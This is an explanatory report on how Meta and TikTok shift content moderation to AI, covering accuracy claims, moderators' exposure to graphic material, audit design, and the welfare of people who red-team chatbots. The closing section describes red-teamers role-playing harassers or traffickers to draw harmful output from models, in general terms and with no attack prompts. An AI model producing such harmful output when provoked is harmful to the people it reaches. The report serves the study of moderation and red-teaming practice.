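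News outlets disagree about when Meta replaced the first half of the requests. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts it in 2025, while reports of the same story by the Ukrainian news site Ekonomichna Pravda (2026) and the Chinese site ifeng (2026) put it in 2026. The later date is more likely, because in March 2026 Meta was still describing its advanced systems as an experiment. If that date is right, Meta replaced half of the requests in under six months, after announcing a gradual change that would take years.

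Meta reportedly wants AI to handle more than 90% of review requests for certain types of content by the end of 2026. Social Media Today took this to mean that AI would soon make virtually all decisions about posts and advertisements, and applied the 90% figure to review staff in its headline. But AI's overall share could be lower. For example, if the chosen types account for half of all requests, and AI handles 90% of those and 50% of the rest, it handles 70% overall. Staff numbers could fall by more or less than that, because difficult cases take longer.

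The Financial Times's sources said the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year and help pay for its spending on AI. Meta denied that saving money was the purpose and said the new systems did better work.

### The dispute over Meta's accuracy

Meta bases that claim on tests carried out since March. It says that, on average, the language models made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and found 10% more violations. Ekonomichna Pravda describes the tests as preliminary.

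Both figures are relative, so how much they matter depends on how well the reviewers did. If reviewers were wrong in 10 of every 100 decisions, the models were wrong in 8.7, but if reviewers were wrong in only two, the models were wrong in 1.74, a difference users would hardly notice. The models also found 10% more violations, so if both checked the same posts, the reviewers must have missed at least 9% of all violations.

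Meta has not published the number of posts in the tests, how it chose them or which languages they were in. An average can hide poor results in some languages. Suppose 80% of the test posts were in English, and reviewers made mistakes at the same rate in every language. The models could then make 25% fewer mistakes than reviewers in English and 35% more in other languages, and still make 13% fewer overall. Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but this figure doesn't measure how accurate the systems are in those languages.

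It is also unclear who supplied the correct answers for the test. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares AI decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before it uses a system, but doesn't say whether the 13% figure comes from such a comparison. This matters because, as heise reports, the models' training data included reviewers' decisions on appeals. If similar reviewers also supplied the test answers, the models had been trained on the same kind of decisions they were tested against, which could give them an advantage over the frontline reviewers. Those reviewers may also have had only seconds for each post.

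In more detailed results published in March, Meta reported finding 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and cutting user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. For adult sexual solicitation, AI caught twice as many violations as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. None of these results covers graphic violence, though taking it out of the queue would help reviewers most. The solicitation result is also far better than the later averages, so if the tests were comparable, the gains in other categories must have been below average.

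One Meta employee told the Financial Times that the models still removed harmless posts or made them less visible, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. According to heise, people inside Meta also complained that the company lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejected the criticism.

In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's AI moderation systems had trouble with nuance, particularly outside English. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) repeats one employee's comment: "It's been really a mess". The employees also described "skeleton teams" of human staff, some of which had lost half their members. One employee tried to raise a problem with other teams and found that Meta had disbanded them.

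Meta told the Guardian that it applied the same rules to everyone, that claims of political bias were baseless and that users could appeal. It also gave 13% and 10% as the results of its latest tests, the same figures it had given in June. By the time it repeated them, Meta had told staff to stop using Google's Gemini for moderation and switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Either the two models performed almost identically or the figures don't describe the model now in use.

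bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) adds a count by the monitoring group Repro Uncensored. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many a month. This fits the employees' account but is weak evidence for it, because more users may have reported their cases to the group, and some of the takedowns came before the March announcement.

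Meta and its employees could both be right. Employees hear about the failures, while a test average also includes the easy cases that went well. And a lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors. If AI makes 15% more decisions than the people it replaced, with a 13% lower error rate, the total number of mistakes stays about the same, and at higher volumes it rises. The employees spoke anonymously and some may fear for their jobs, but Meta has billions of dollars at stake and holds all the test data. Aswad and colleagues asked the company to publish its results, broken down to show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. Until it does, the 13% figure is not a sound basis for removing most human review.

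### TikTok's 97%

TikTok publishes more regular figures. In the second quarter of 2026 it removed about 188.3 million videos, 97.4% of them through automated systems, the highest share so far (allAfrica's *Kenya*, 2026). Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* and the Kenyan site Khusoko provide figures for the two previous quarters.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Removed by automation | Automated share | Other removals | Videos reinstated |
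|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last of 2025 | 175.3 million | 152.6 million | 87.0% | 22.7 million | 8.4 million |
| First of 2026 | 184.0 million | 178.0 million | 96.7% | 6.0 million | 8.8 million |
| Second of 2026 | 188.3 million | 183.3 million | 97.4% | 5.0 million | 6.3 million |

TikTok's non-automated removals fell by more than three quarters in six months, but the figures don't show that the amount of content its moderators see fell by as much.

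These figures, like TikTok's European ones, leave out every video that a moderator watched and allowed. Users published more than 42.2 billion videos in the second quarter, and TikTok removed fewer than one in 200. If moderators had watched 0.1% of the videos that stayed up, they would have seen 42 million, over eight times the five million in the table.

Appeals add to the number of videos that people watch. TikTok sends appeals to human moderators, according to a 2024 copy of its content moderation page. If it still does, people watched the 6.3 million videos that TikTok reinstated in the second quarter, as well as every video whose appeal failed. The reinstated videos alone outnumber the removals that were not automated.

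The automated share can also rise without reducing the harmful content that moderators see. If software starts deleting another 100 million spam videos that no person would have reviewed, the share goes up but moderators still review the same material. Changes in what TikTok counts can have a similar effect. In the European Union, TikTok (2025) reported removing 27.8 million items in the first half of 2025. For the second half it reported about 112 million, but this total included comments for the first time, as Global Dating Insights points out. Comments are short and numerous, and reading one is very different from watching a video.

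Staff numbers in the European Union don't closely follow the automated share either. They fell sharply from October 2024 but have recently risen slightly. TikTok added 64 moderators in the EU between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). Over the same period, the share of removals without human review rose from 93.8% to 94.1%.

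The automated share of removals counts every video equally, whether it shows a banned product or a murder. Regulated goods and sensitive or mature themes were the main reasons for removals in the European Union in the second half of 2025, Social Media Today reports. If software handles most of those and people handle the murders, moderators could still face a very distressing queue even when the automated share is high. To show how much it had spared its moderators, TikTok would have to publish the hours they spend on severe material, per person and over time. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC repeats a claim that automation has cut remaining staff's exposure to graphic content by as much as 60%, but cites only unnamed reports.

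TikTok (2026) presented its low restoration rate as evidence of accuracy. It restored under 5% of removed videos in the last quarter of 2025. This measure counts a wrongful removal as correct if the user doesn't appeal or loses the appeal. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact lost an appeal after TikTok's automated systems flagged a video in which a fact-checker explained how to avoid misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok had classed the video as violent and criminal behaviour, according to Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026).

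TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the European Union in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct". Even if that figure is right, the platform is so large that the remaining 2.4% of roughly 105 million automated removals is about 2.5 million mistakes in six months, which leaves many users with a grievance.

### Reviewers who trained their replacements

The language models that took over half of Meta's review requests had learned from human reviewers' past decisions. At TikTok, moderation was automatic by default, and human moderators similarly helped to improve the machine-learning tools by giving feedback, according to Euronews's (2024) description of the company's 2024 report for the European Union.

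infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026), a Swiss report on moderators at the two platforms, states that they spent years looking at the worst material on social media and that nobody told them what it was for. They could have found some of this out, since Meta states publicly that every reviewer decision trains its technology, but a statement on a company website is a poor substitute for telling people before they take the job. If they had known, they could have asked for higher pay or better severance terms, or looked for other work sooner.

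TikTok cited technology when it announced job cuts. In October 2024 it told British moderators by email that the proposed redundancies would let it "further leverage advanced technology for greater accuracy, consistency, and scalability". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024) reports that the email ended with a link to wellbeing resources. When TikTok announced further cuts in August 2025, it told AFP that it was concentrating its work in fewer places and would reshape moderation "with the benefit of technological advancements", according to SpaceDaily.

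Some former staff doubt that AI systems can manage without human moderators. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, that moderators protect the public from what the algorithms miss. Burne (2026) reports in *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe* that a former Meta trainer also considers human reviewers essential. Both sympathise with their old profession, but the way the systems learn gives some support to their view.

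Reviewers' decisions are imperfect training data, and the Oversight Board warned in 2024 that automation amplifies human error. A moderator with 21 seconds for each video will make some hasty decisions. Decisions on appeals are probably more careful, since a second person has looked at the case. But users mostly appeal when a platform removes something of theirs, so appeal decisions are more useful for training a model to avoid wrongful removals than to catch violations that everyone missed.

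Cutting reviewers also leaves fewer new human decisions to train the AI on. A language model can't learn from the written policy alone that a harmless word became a slur last month. Someone has to notice the new meaning, and when AI handles nine out of ten reviews, far fewer people read the posts where it would appear.

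## What people still review: difficult cases, appeals and audits

When AI takes over part of a review queue, each remaining reviewer's exposure to graphic material changes by a factor of g/s, where g is the share of graphic items that still reaches people and s is the share of reviewers the platform keeps.

On a hypothetical platform, 100 reviewers handle 1,000,000 items, 100,000 of them graphic. AI then starts deciding 90% of all items but only 80% of the graphic ones.

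| Graphic items decided by AI | Reviewers kept | Graphic items people see | Graphic items per reviewer | g/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 80% | 10 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 |
| 80% | 20 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 95% | 10 | 5,000 | 500 | 0.5 |

In the second row, people's total exposure to graphic material falls by 80%, but each of the ten remaining reviewers sees twice as much of it as before. Each still handles 10,000 items, so a manager who tracked only workload would notice no change. If a platform cuts staff in proportion to the number of items people review, exposure per reviewer rises whenever AI takes a smaller share of graphic items than of all items. That could easily happen, because a film of a killing may be news, evidence or propaganda, while most spam is easy to recognise.

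The formula holds only if users post the same amount of graphic material as before. If that amount grows by a factor of v, exposure per reviewer changes by a factor of vg/s. The formula also counts every item equally, whatever its length. A TikTok moderator told Gebrekidan that reviewing a livestream meant watching all of it, even when it lasted several hours.

### Estimating the two shares for TikTok

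TikTok publishes enough data to attempt a rough estimate, although its figures don't separate graphic material from other violations. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth* says TikTok had 5,807 moderators for the European Union in December 2024. TikTok reported 3,738 in August 2026. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an s of about 0.64.

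The closest substitute for g is the change in the number of videos removed without automation. The early figures come from B360's *TikTok releases Q1 2025 enforcement report removes nearly 19m videos in Nepal* (2025) and Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*.

| Quarter | Removed by automation | Other removals | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
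| First of 2025 | 184.4 million | 26.6 million | 87.4% |
| Third of 2025 | 186.6 million | 17.9 million | 91.2% |
| Last of 2025 | 152.6 million | 22.7 million | 87.0% |
| Second of 2026 | 183.3 million | 5.0 million | 97.4% |

Between the first and last rows, other removals fell to 19% of their earlier level. Dividing 0.19 by 0.64 gives about 0.29, so each moderator would be removing 71% fewer videos. Exposure to graphic material could have risen only if the graphic share of those removals had more than tripled.

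The estimate favours TikTok because it leaves out appeals. B360 says people reviewed the 7.5 million videos that TikTok reinstated in early 2025. Adding reinstated videos to both ends of the comparison raises the factor from 0.29 to 0.51. Including rejected appeals and videos that moderators watched and left up would change it again, by an unknown amount. The calculation also compares worldwide removals with European staff numbers. Each moderator probably handles fewer violations than in early 2025, but how much less graphic material they see is unknown.

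The table also shows that automation removed slightly fewer videos in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2025. Its share of removals rose because people removed far fewer, even as uploads grew from roughly 23 billion a quarter to more than 42 billion. Users may be breaking the rules less often, or AI may be removing the videos that people used to catch while easier violations have become rarer. More harmful videos may also be staying up because fewer people are looking for them, which would expose users to material that moderators used to see.

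One of the London moderators told Gebrekidan that AI had caused "massive leakages" of graphic and pornographic videos into people's feeds. A single moderator can't know how common that is. TikTok says it removes more than 90% of violating videos before anyone views them, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). But that percentage covers only the videos TikTok removed, so it doesn't show how common the leakages are either.

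### Job cuts and changing queues

Announcements of job cuts are a poor guide to s. TikTok put about 400 London jobs at risk in 2025, but roughly a third were in a team that did data labelling and similar work (Quinn, *Campaigners Demand TikTok "Comes Clean" Over AI Job Cuts*). The company told MPs that the change would rely on "AI, third parties and specialist teams". If outsourcing firms take over some of the queue, s should include their staff too, because leaving them out would exaggerate each remaining worker's exposure.

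Later cuts are even harder to interpret. In August 2026, TikTok announced 250 job cuts in the United States and planned to close its Nashville office, according to Begeek's *TikTok réduit ses équipes de modération aux États-Unis* (2026). A month earlier, it had cut trust and safety staff in several countries but didn't tell a Singapore newspaper how many of them were in Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026).

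Moderators in London said that TikTok used to send videos through two rounds of review. Moderators in the Global South, including staff of the outsourcing firm Teleperformance in Nairobi, did the first round, which contained the most graphic material. The London moderators reviewed what was left. They said their queue became more graphic after TikTok ended this system.

These accounts date from before the cuts of August 2025, and they describe TikTok redistributing material among people rather than AI leaving them with harder cases. London moderators may have seen more of this material and Nairobi moderators less. An average g/s for the whole company would not show that difference, so a platform would need to calculate g/s separately for each site and queue.

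### The claim of a 60% cut in exposure

MEXC reports a cut of "as much as 60%" in graphic exposure, but it names no source and it is unclear what the figure measures, so it doesn't fill the gap. TikTok's own statements support the claim that exposure is falling, but they don't confirm the figure. In August 2025 TikTok said its investment was helping to reduce how often reviewers saw distressing footage, according to the BBC's *TikTok puts hundreds of UK content moderator jobs at risk*. The Citizen's *TikTok removes over 1.1 million videos for violating guidelines* reports that when TikTok began testing large language models for moderation, it said they could improve moderators' wellbeing "by requiring them to review less content".

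TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a summary of its report under the European Union's law on online platforms, doesn't mention exposure. Neither does the letter TikTok sent in April 2025 to the British parliamentary committee that was questioning it about moderation. A measured result would have been useful in both.

The 60% figure means little without a unit and a starting date. If the total number of graphic items that people saw fell by 60%, g is 0.4. Each moderator would then see 38% fewer items if 64% of moderators remained, but 20% more if only a third did. If the 60% already refers to each moderator, staff cuts don't change it. "As much as" may also mean that the figure comes from the team or type of content where automation worked best.

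No large platform appears to publish how much graphic material each worker sees, and European law hasn't changed this. The European Commission's *DSA brings transparency* gives examples of what platforms should report, including the number of items removed and the error rates of automated systems. A platform can report all of this without disclosing its reviewers' exposure. It would already have the data to measure exposure if it recorded which reviewer opened each item, for how long, and which rule the item broke.

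### New events, coded language and small languages

TikTok told the parliamentary committee in a letter, *Follow-ups from 25 February oral evidence session* (2025), that AI screens everything users upload and sends possible violations to people for review. The company also said that, with 91% of removals automated, staff could concentrate on appeals, consultations with outside experts and fast-moving events (reported in Social TV's *TikTok strengthens platform safety efforts*).

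Fast-moving events are difficult because a model has few examples to learn from on the first day. After the knife attack in Southport, England, in July 2024, false claims spread online and riots followed. TikTok set up a command centre of more than 100 people from ten teams, who helped direct its moderators. The company removed tens of thousands of videos and comments at the height of the unrest.

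TikTok may allow graphic footage that is in the public interest, such as the aftermath of a bombing, but keep it out of recommendations or restrict it to adults. A reviewer in such a crisis therefore has to work out whether the footage is genuine, whether it is from the event in question and who should see it, which usually means watching it closely.

Coded language causes similar trouble, although Meta says its newer systems quickly pick up changing slang and emoji meanings.

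Small languages have few labelled examples and few reviewers. TikTok's London office eventually covered more than 70 language markets. One moderator told Gebrekidan that in the early days, Portuguese speakers used translation tools to review videos in languages they barely knew. Suppose four people review a language and AI can safely decide only half of its graphic items. If the platform keeps one reviewer, that person sees twice as many graphic items as before (g/s = 0.5/0.25 = 2) and has no colleague to share them with.

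A former moderator for sub-Saharan Africa said that users elsewhere added the region's hashtags to violent videos to avoid being caught. If this is common, the regions a platform moderates least effectively may attract the material its reviewers most need help with.

### Appeals and reports to the police

Appeals go to people partly because rerunning the model that removed a post would probably produce the same result. Meta has promised to keep people in charge of appeals over disabled accounts, but it has made no such promise about appeals over single posts, so it could let AI decide those.

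The volume of appeals can be large even when AI makes almost all of the original decisions. TikTok (2025) says that appeal rates stayed steady as it automated more. TikTok reinstated 6.3 million videos in the second quarter of 2026. If one appeal in four succeeded (an invented rate), people would have watched about 25 million appealed videos, five times the number removed without automation, and judged about 19 million of them to be violations. Appealed videos are probably milder than average, because people who upload extreme content, such as a beheading, have little reason to expect an appeal to succeed.

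At Meta, people also still handle reports to the police. A false report could put an innocent person under investigation, and someone could die if a threat is missed. Reviewers have to examine the threat or violence itself, so automation does little to reduce their exposure. TikTok's trust and safety workers do related work, helping users who may be about to harm themselves. Most of those Gebrekidan describes started as moderators, so they had already been exposed to harmful content.

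### Child sexual abuse material

Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in Britain, the United States and many other countries. A platform therefore can't give them to just any annotator, or keep a collection for testing its classifiers as it would with hate speech. Platforms in the United States must report apparent abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. In Britain, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, assess reported images and work to get them taken down.

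These restrictions only take effect once a person or system has identified what an image shows, so ordinary moderators still come across abuse in their queues. The former TikTok moderator Lynda Ouazar mentioned child sexual exploitation and rape when she described the job to Elton.

Software can spare people from seeing known images repeatedly. It computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, from each upload and compares it with the fingerprints of images that analysts have already classified. In principle, only the first copy needs a human viewer. But American law can give companies a reason to have employees view matched images anyway. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that the police should have obtained a warrant before opening images that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had viewed. Other American courts have ruled differently on similar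 searches. Where the ruling applies, an employee who opens the file first can save investigators from having to get a warrant to view it, but the employee then has to see the image.

AI-generated abuse material weakens the protection that hashing offers, because a newly generated image matches nothing on the list. New images that reach analysts therefore add to their work, and each may take longer to assess than an ordinary photograph because the analyst may have to judge whether the child is real. That judgement matters because a real child may be in danger, and people can use AI to alter photographs of real children.

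The number of such images in circulation exaggerates the effect, however, because a thousand exact copies of one generated image need only one assessment. Analysts' exposure depends on the number of new images that software can't classify with enough confidence. If that number doubles and the team stays the same size, each analyst's exposure doubles too. A platform can't solve the problem by quickly hiring from an outsourcing firm, because the work requires legal authority, training and close supervision.

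### How many items an audit needs

A platform that wants to know how often its AI makes mistakes has to check a sample of decisions that nobody reviewed the first time. The required sample size is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/e²

where p is the expected error rate, e is the acceptable margin and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. To estimate an error rate of 5% to within one percentage point, the platform needs 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95/0.0001, or about 1,825 items. Halving the margin to half a point quadruples the sample to about 7,300.

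On a large platform, the sample size an audit needs hardly depends on the number of posts. A random sample of 1,825 is enough for a single overall figure whether the AI made ten million decisions or a billion. But a model can work well on English spam and badly on Amharic hate speech, and an overall figure won't show the difference. Equally precise figures for 10 categories in each of 30 languages would require 300 samples of 1,825, or 547,500 items per audit round. Spreading the original 1,825 across those 300 groups would leave about six items in each, far too few to judge how well the model works in any of them.

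Reviewing 547,500 items at two minutes each takes 18,250 hours, which would require about 38 full-time reviewers if the platform repeats the audit every quarter. Having two people check each item would double that. For TikTok, an audit of this size would cover only 0.3% of the videos that automation removed in the second quarter of 2026, but it would be equal in number to about 11% of the removals that involved something other than automation.

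Small languages again fare worst. If AI removed only 1,000 posts in one category and language, the platform could use a somewhat smaller sample but would still need about 646 posts for the same precision, so people would have to look at nearly two thirds of the material that automation was supposed to spare them.

Auditing removals also exposes people to a high concentration of harmful material. If 5% of removals are mistakes, an auditor who checks 1,825 posts removed for graphic violence would see about 1,734 (95%) that were graphic. In the invented platform's remaining queue, only one item in five was graphic.

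A platform can reduce this exposure by accepting less precise estimates for the worst material. Widening the margin of error from one percentage point to two cuts the sample from 1,825 to 457. That trade-off seems reasonable for beheading videos, where few removals are likely to be mistaken, but less so for war footage, where wrongful removals can destroy evidence or silence witnesses.

### Checking what stays up

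To find violations that AI missed, a platform has to sample the posts it left up, not just audit the ones it removed. Almost all of the posts left up are harmless. If 0.1% of them break the rules, a sample of 1,825 will contain about two violations. Estimating that rate to within 0.02 percentage points takes a sample of about 96,000 posts, of which about 96 would be violations. Reviewing them is tedious but exposes reviewers to relatively little harmful content.

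Such an audit depends on extremely accurate reviewers. If they wrongly mark 0.1% of harmless posts as violations, they roughly double the estimated rate. Checking only posts that a classifier flags, as in OpenAI's 2022 labelling, would take less work, but the platform would have to adjust its estimate to account for how the posts were selected.

Published accuracy figures often leave out what a reader needs to interpret them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram. That is a percentage of all content, not of removals, and people produce hundreds of billions of items a quarter. If Meta removed 1% of all content, for example, nearly a tenth of its removals could be wrong and the claim would still be true. Meta also reports that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals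 for a short time in late 2025. An audit that sampled only one week of the quarter could easily have missed the increase.

An outsider can't tell from TikTok's published accuracy figures whether its AI got worse during 2025. In the European Union, TikTok reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of the year and 97.6% for automated decisions in the second half, which would mean the error rate tripled from 0.8% to 2.4%. But TikTok began counting comments in the second period and may also have changed how it measured accuracy.

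### Where gold labels come from

Gold labels usually come from experienced staff. At TikTok, quality analysts settle cases in which moderators disagree. One analyst, who had been promoted to the role, told Gebrekidan that she saw less distressing material than moderators did but sometimes still reviewed "quite a lot of graphic imagery". She remembered a video of a kidnapped man in Lebanon whose captors had mutilated him.

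Gold labels can be wrong, and workers may pay for that too. Suppose moderators make yes-or-no decisions, a particular moderator is right 94% of the time and the gold labels are right 95% of the time, with the errors unrelated. The moderator agrees with the gold label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.896

The measured accuracy is 89.6%, just under the London moderators' 90% target, so a competent moderator could be put on a performance improvement plan. Moderators could dispute the scores, but one called the process stressful and a waste of everyone's time.

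Appeal decisions alone make poor gold labels. A dataset built from them would record TikTok's removal of the Full Fact video as correct, because the charity lost its appeal. Teams that need reliable labels have to review each case again, ideally with more time and without knowing what the AI or the first reviewer decided.

### Models that check other models

Meta plans to use AI tools to help measure the prevalence of violating content, which is roughly how much of what users view breaks the rules. A model can check millions of posts without exposing human reviewers to psychological harm, and platforms could audit moderation in less widely spoken languages much more often. A second model can also flag suspicious decisions for people to review, so they spend less time on routine ones.

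An AI model that audits another may make the same mistakes, especially if both learned from the same labels. If the moderating model is wrong in 5% of cases and the auditing model shares half of those errors, the measured error rate will be only 2.5%, assuming the auditing model raises no false alarms. Checking another ten million posts will reduce the sampling error but will not correct the underestimate.

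People can correct this with a fairly small random sample. The auditing model first checks a very large sample of decisions. People then check a random part of it, and the platform corrects the model's estimate by the difference between the two sets of judgements:

estimated error rate = model's rate on the large sample + (people's rate − model's rate on the small sample)

Suppose the model and the people disagree about 1% of decisions, equally often in each direction. The small sample then needs about 385 items for a margin of error of one percentage point, compared with 1,825 in an ordinary audit. Across 300 groups, people would check 115,500 items instead of 547,500, or 79% fewer. The formula is only approximate here because each sample would contain about four disagreements. If the model and the people disagree about 5% of decisions, the sample has to be at least as large as in an ordinary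 audit.

This method works only if people review a random sample. If they reviewed only the cases on which the two models disagree, which look most likely to contain mistakes, nobody would check the items that both models get wrong in the same way. People therefore have to review some items on which the models agree, including graphic ones.

Gold labels also keep measurements comparable over time. Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* that adult nudity on Instagram appeared to increase because measurement had improved, not because views of such content had risen. When a platform replaces its auditing model, it can run the old and new versions on the same human-checked sample to avoid mistaking a change in the model for a change in what users see.

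Even a well-designed audit takes the platform's definitions for granted. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 16 queer participants examined four invented AI systems. The group that looked at moderation asked who had defined "sexually explicit", and argued that automated classifiers can treat drag performers and transgender people as sexual regardless of context. If the gold labels contain the same assumption, a model that wrongly removes images of these people will score well.

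The groups had only 30 minutes for their analysis, and the researchers didn't compare the workshop with a conventional audit, so the workshop can't show how much such an audit would miss. It is still reasonable to include affected people, since they may question a label that everyone else accepts. But Pranav and colleagues report that participants were concerned that queer annotators face concentrated exposure to homophobic and transphobic abuse. A platform that recruits them to improve its audits would be asking them to read abuse aimed at people like themselves.

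## Red-teaming: people who make models produce harmful output

Red-teamers have to get a model to produce harmful material, whereas moderators and auditors read material that already exists. How much red-teamers see therefore depends partly on how good they are at the job.

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) describe how a red-teamer takes on the role of someone who might misuse the model, such as a harasser or a sex trafficker, works out what that person would try, and judges how harmful the model's answer is. The red-teamer may also play a user who means no harm, such as a person with a history of eating disorders who asks for dieting advice and may get a dangerous answer.

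Playing a role convincingly can take research. One red-teamer read white supremacist blogs to learn how their authors talk, then went through the material with colleagues.

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues recruited crowdworkers to red-team a chatbot for Anthropic. The crowdworkers wrote a short description of their plan, then talked to the chatbot, usually for one to four turns, picking the more harmful of two answers each time. A four-turn conversation meant writing four messages and reading eight answers. They then rated their success from 0 to 4 and started again, typically on a new topic. Red-teamers at AI companies also have to document what the model produced and how much harm it could do, so they reread the worst answers after the conversation ends.

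Red-teamers try to elicit harmful output, so an hour without any, which a moderator would welcome, may mean that their attacks failed. They also write the prompts, perhaps in the voice of an abuser, and can feel responsible for the model's replies. Psychologists use the term moral injury for the distress of doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs.

### Interviews, surveys and comparisons

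No published study appears to give a rate of PTSD, depression or any other disorder among red-teamers. Such rates do exist for moderators, although they come from questionnaires and interviews and are imperfect.

The main early evidence comes from Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, who studied moderators, data labellers and red-teamers between June and August 2023. They surveyed 67 people, interviewed 22 and held workshops with 14. Nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did red-teaming, many of them alongside other work. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, collected no new data and argue mainly by comparison with other professions. Gillespie and colleagues also offer observations rather than a new study. The main claims therefore have very different support:

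| Claim about red-teamers | Basis |
|---|---|
| They typically spend 15 hours a week on harmful content | Survey answers from nine red-teamers |
| Longer exposure goes with worse sleep | Survey of 67 workers, about three quarters of them moderators |
| Success can make them feel worse about themselves | Workers' own accounts |
| Playing a role can change how they see themselves | Comparison with actors and undercover police |
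| Taking part in harm can injure people in ways that watching it doesn't | Comparison with soldiers and slaughterhouse workers |

The survey results are fairly mild. Respondents rated their sleep 3.46 out of 5 on average, between fair and good. Nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point scale. People with more weekly hours of exposure slept worse (r = 0.36), as did those who worked longer without a break (r = 0.43). Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures account for about 13% and 18% of the variation in sleep. All these figures cover the whole sample, and nobody was diagnosed.

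The finding that success can make red-teamers feel worse is more specific to the job. But Zhang and colleagues did not measure how skill relates to guilt, so the finding shows that some people feel this way, not how many. Moral injury was among the three problems on the researchers' list that workshop participants agreed with least. Only one of the 14 participants identified as an AI tester, so that result is also weak evidence about red-teamers.

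Red-teaming may be stressful even though red-teamers know that they are talking to a machine and that, in most cases, no real person is being hurt. That knowledge could still make the work easier than watching a recording of a real killing. As evidence that simulated cruelty can be stressful, Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she made a mistake. The participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. Their reaction was weaker when she communicated only by text, which is how most red-teamers deal with a chatbot. The experiment also can't show whether the stress lasts.

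Of the other comparisons, the one with actors seems closest. Some actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees developed symptoms like those they had performed. Actors, like red-teamers, know that the role is fictional, and their profession has routines for leaving a character behind. The comparison with soldiers is much weaker because it involves real killing. American veterans who had killed people had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for exposure to violence.

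These three works are not fully independent. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote all of them, and Pendse and colleagues take much of their evidence about red-teamers from the other two and from a newspaper essay by two people who had done the work. Pendse and colleagues write that red-teamers report nightmares and symptoms of PTSD. Some individuals may well report these, but the AURA survey found that nightmares were rare, and it did not test for PTSD.

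*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* comes closest to measuring how red-teaming affects the people who do it. The researchers recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of the capital's universities. The participants tried to make chatbots repeat this prejudice in a session of two to two and a half hours, for which they received $38. They completed questionnaires on mood, self-esteem and their view of their own group before and after the session.

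Participants experienced stress and negative thoughts about their group, but also a greater sense of agency, because they saw themselves as protecting others from biased AI. The researchers had turned away seven applicants who reported symptoms such as disturbed sleep or constant alertness. That was a sensible precaution, but it excluded some of the people most likely to be harmed. A single session also can't show what happens to someone who reads insults about their own group every working day.

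### Anthropic's safeguards in 2022

Ganguli and colleagues hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, another freelance platform. To protect them, the researchers consulted people who had worked on trust and safety at large technology companies before starting. Their advice included paying workers for their time, because quotas add to the stress of seeing harmful material.

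The project involved two jobs. All 324 workers were recruited to attack the chatbot. A smaller group from Upwork then reviewed a sample of 1,000 finished conversations, with three people reading each one. The safeguards differed between the jobs:

| Safeguard | Writing attacks | Reviewing conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about the content | Yes | Yes |
| Free choice of topic | Yes | No |
| Pay for time | Only for the 17 on Upwork | Yes, at least $20 an hour |
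| Preview, with the option to skip | No | Yes |
| Group chat with the researchers | Only for those on Upwork | Yes |
| Published well-being results | No | Yes |

Anthropic gave the reviewers more protection because it considered their job riskier. An attacker could avoid a painful subject, whereas a reviewer had no say in what other people had written. That reasoning makes sense for unwanted exposure, but it doesn't cover the guilt or distress that may come from creating the material.

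The Mechanical Turk workers received between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Anthropic found that people could complete at least two sets an hour, which would earn them $15 to $19, at or above California's minimum wage of $15. The instructions encouraged workers to take walks, have tea with a friend and limit their time on the task, but workers were paid by the set, so they earned nothing during breaks. Paying by the set also lowered the quality of the attacks. Some workers reused one sentence with a few words changed, which let them finish sets faster.

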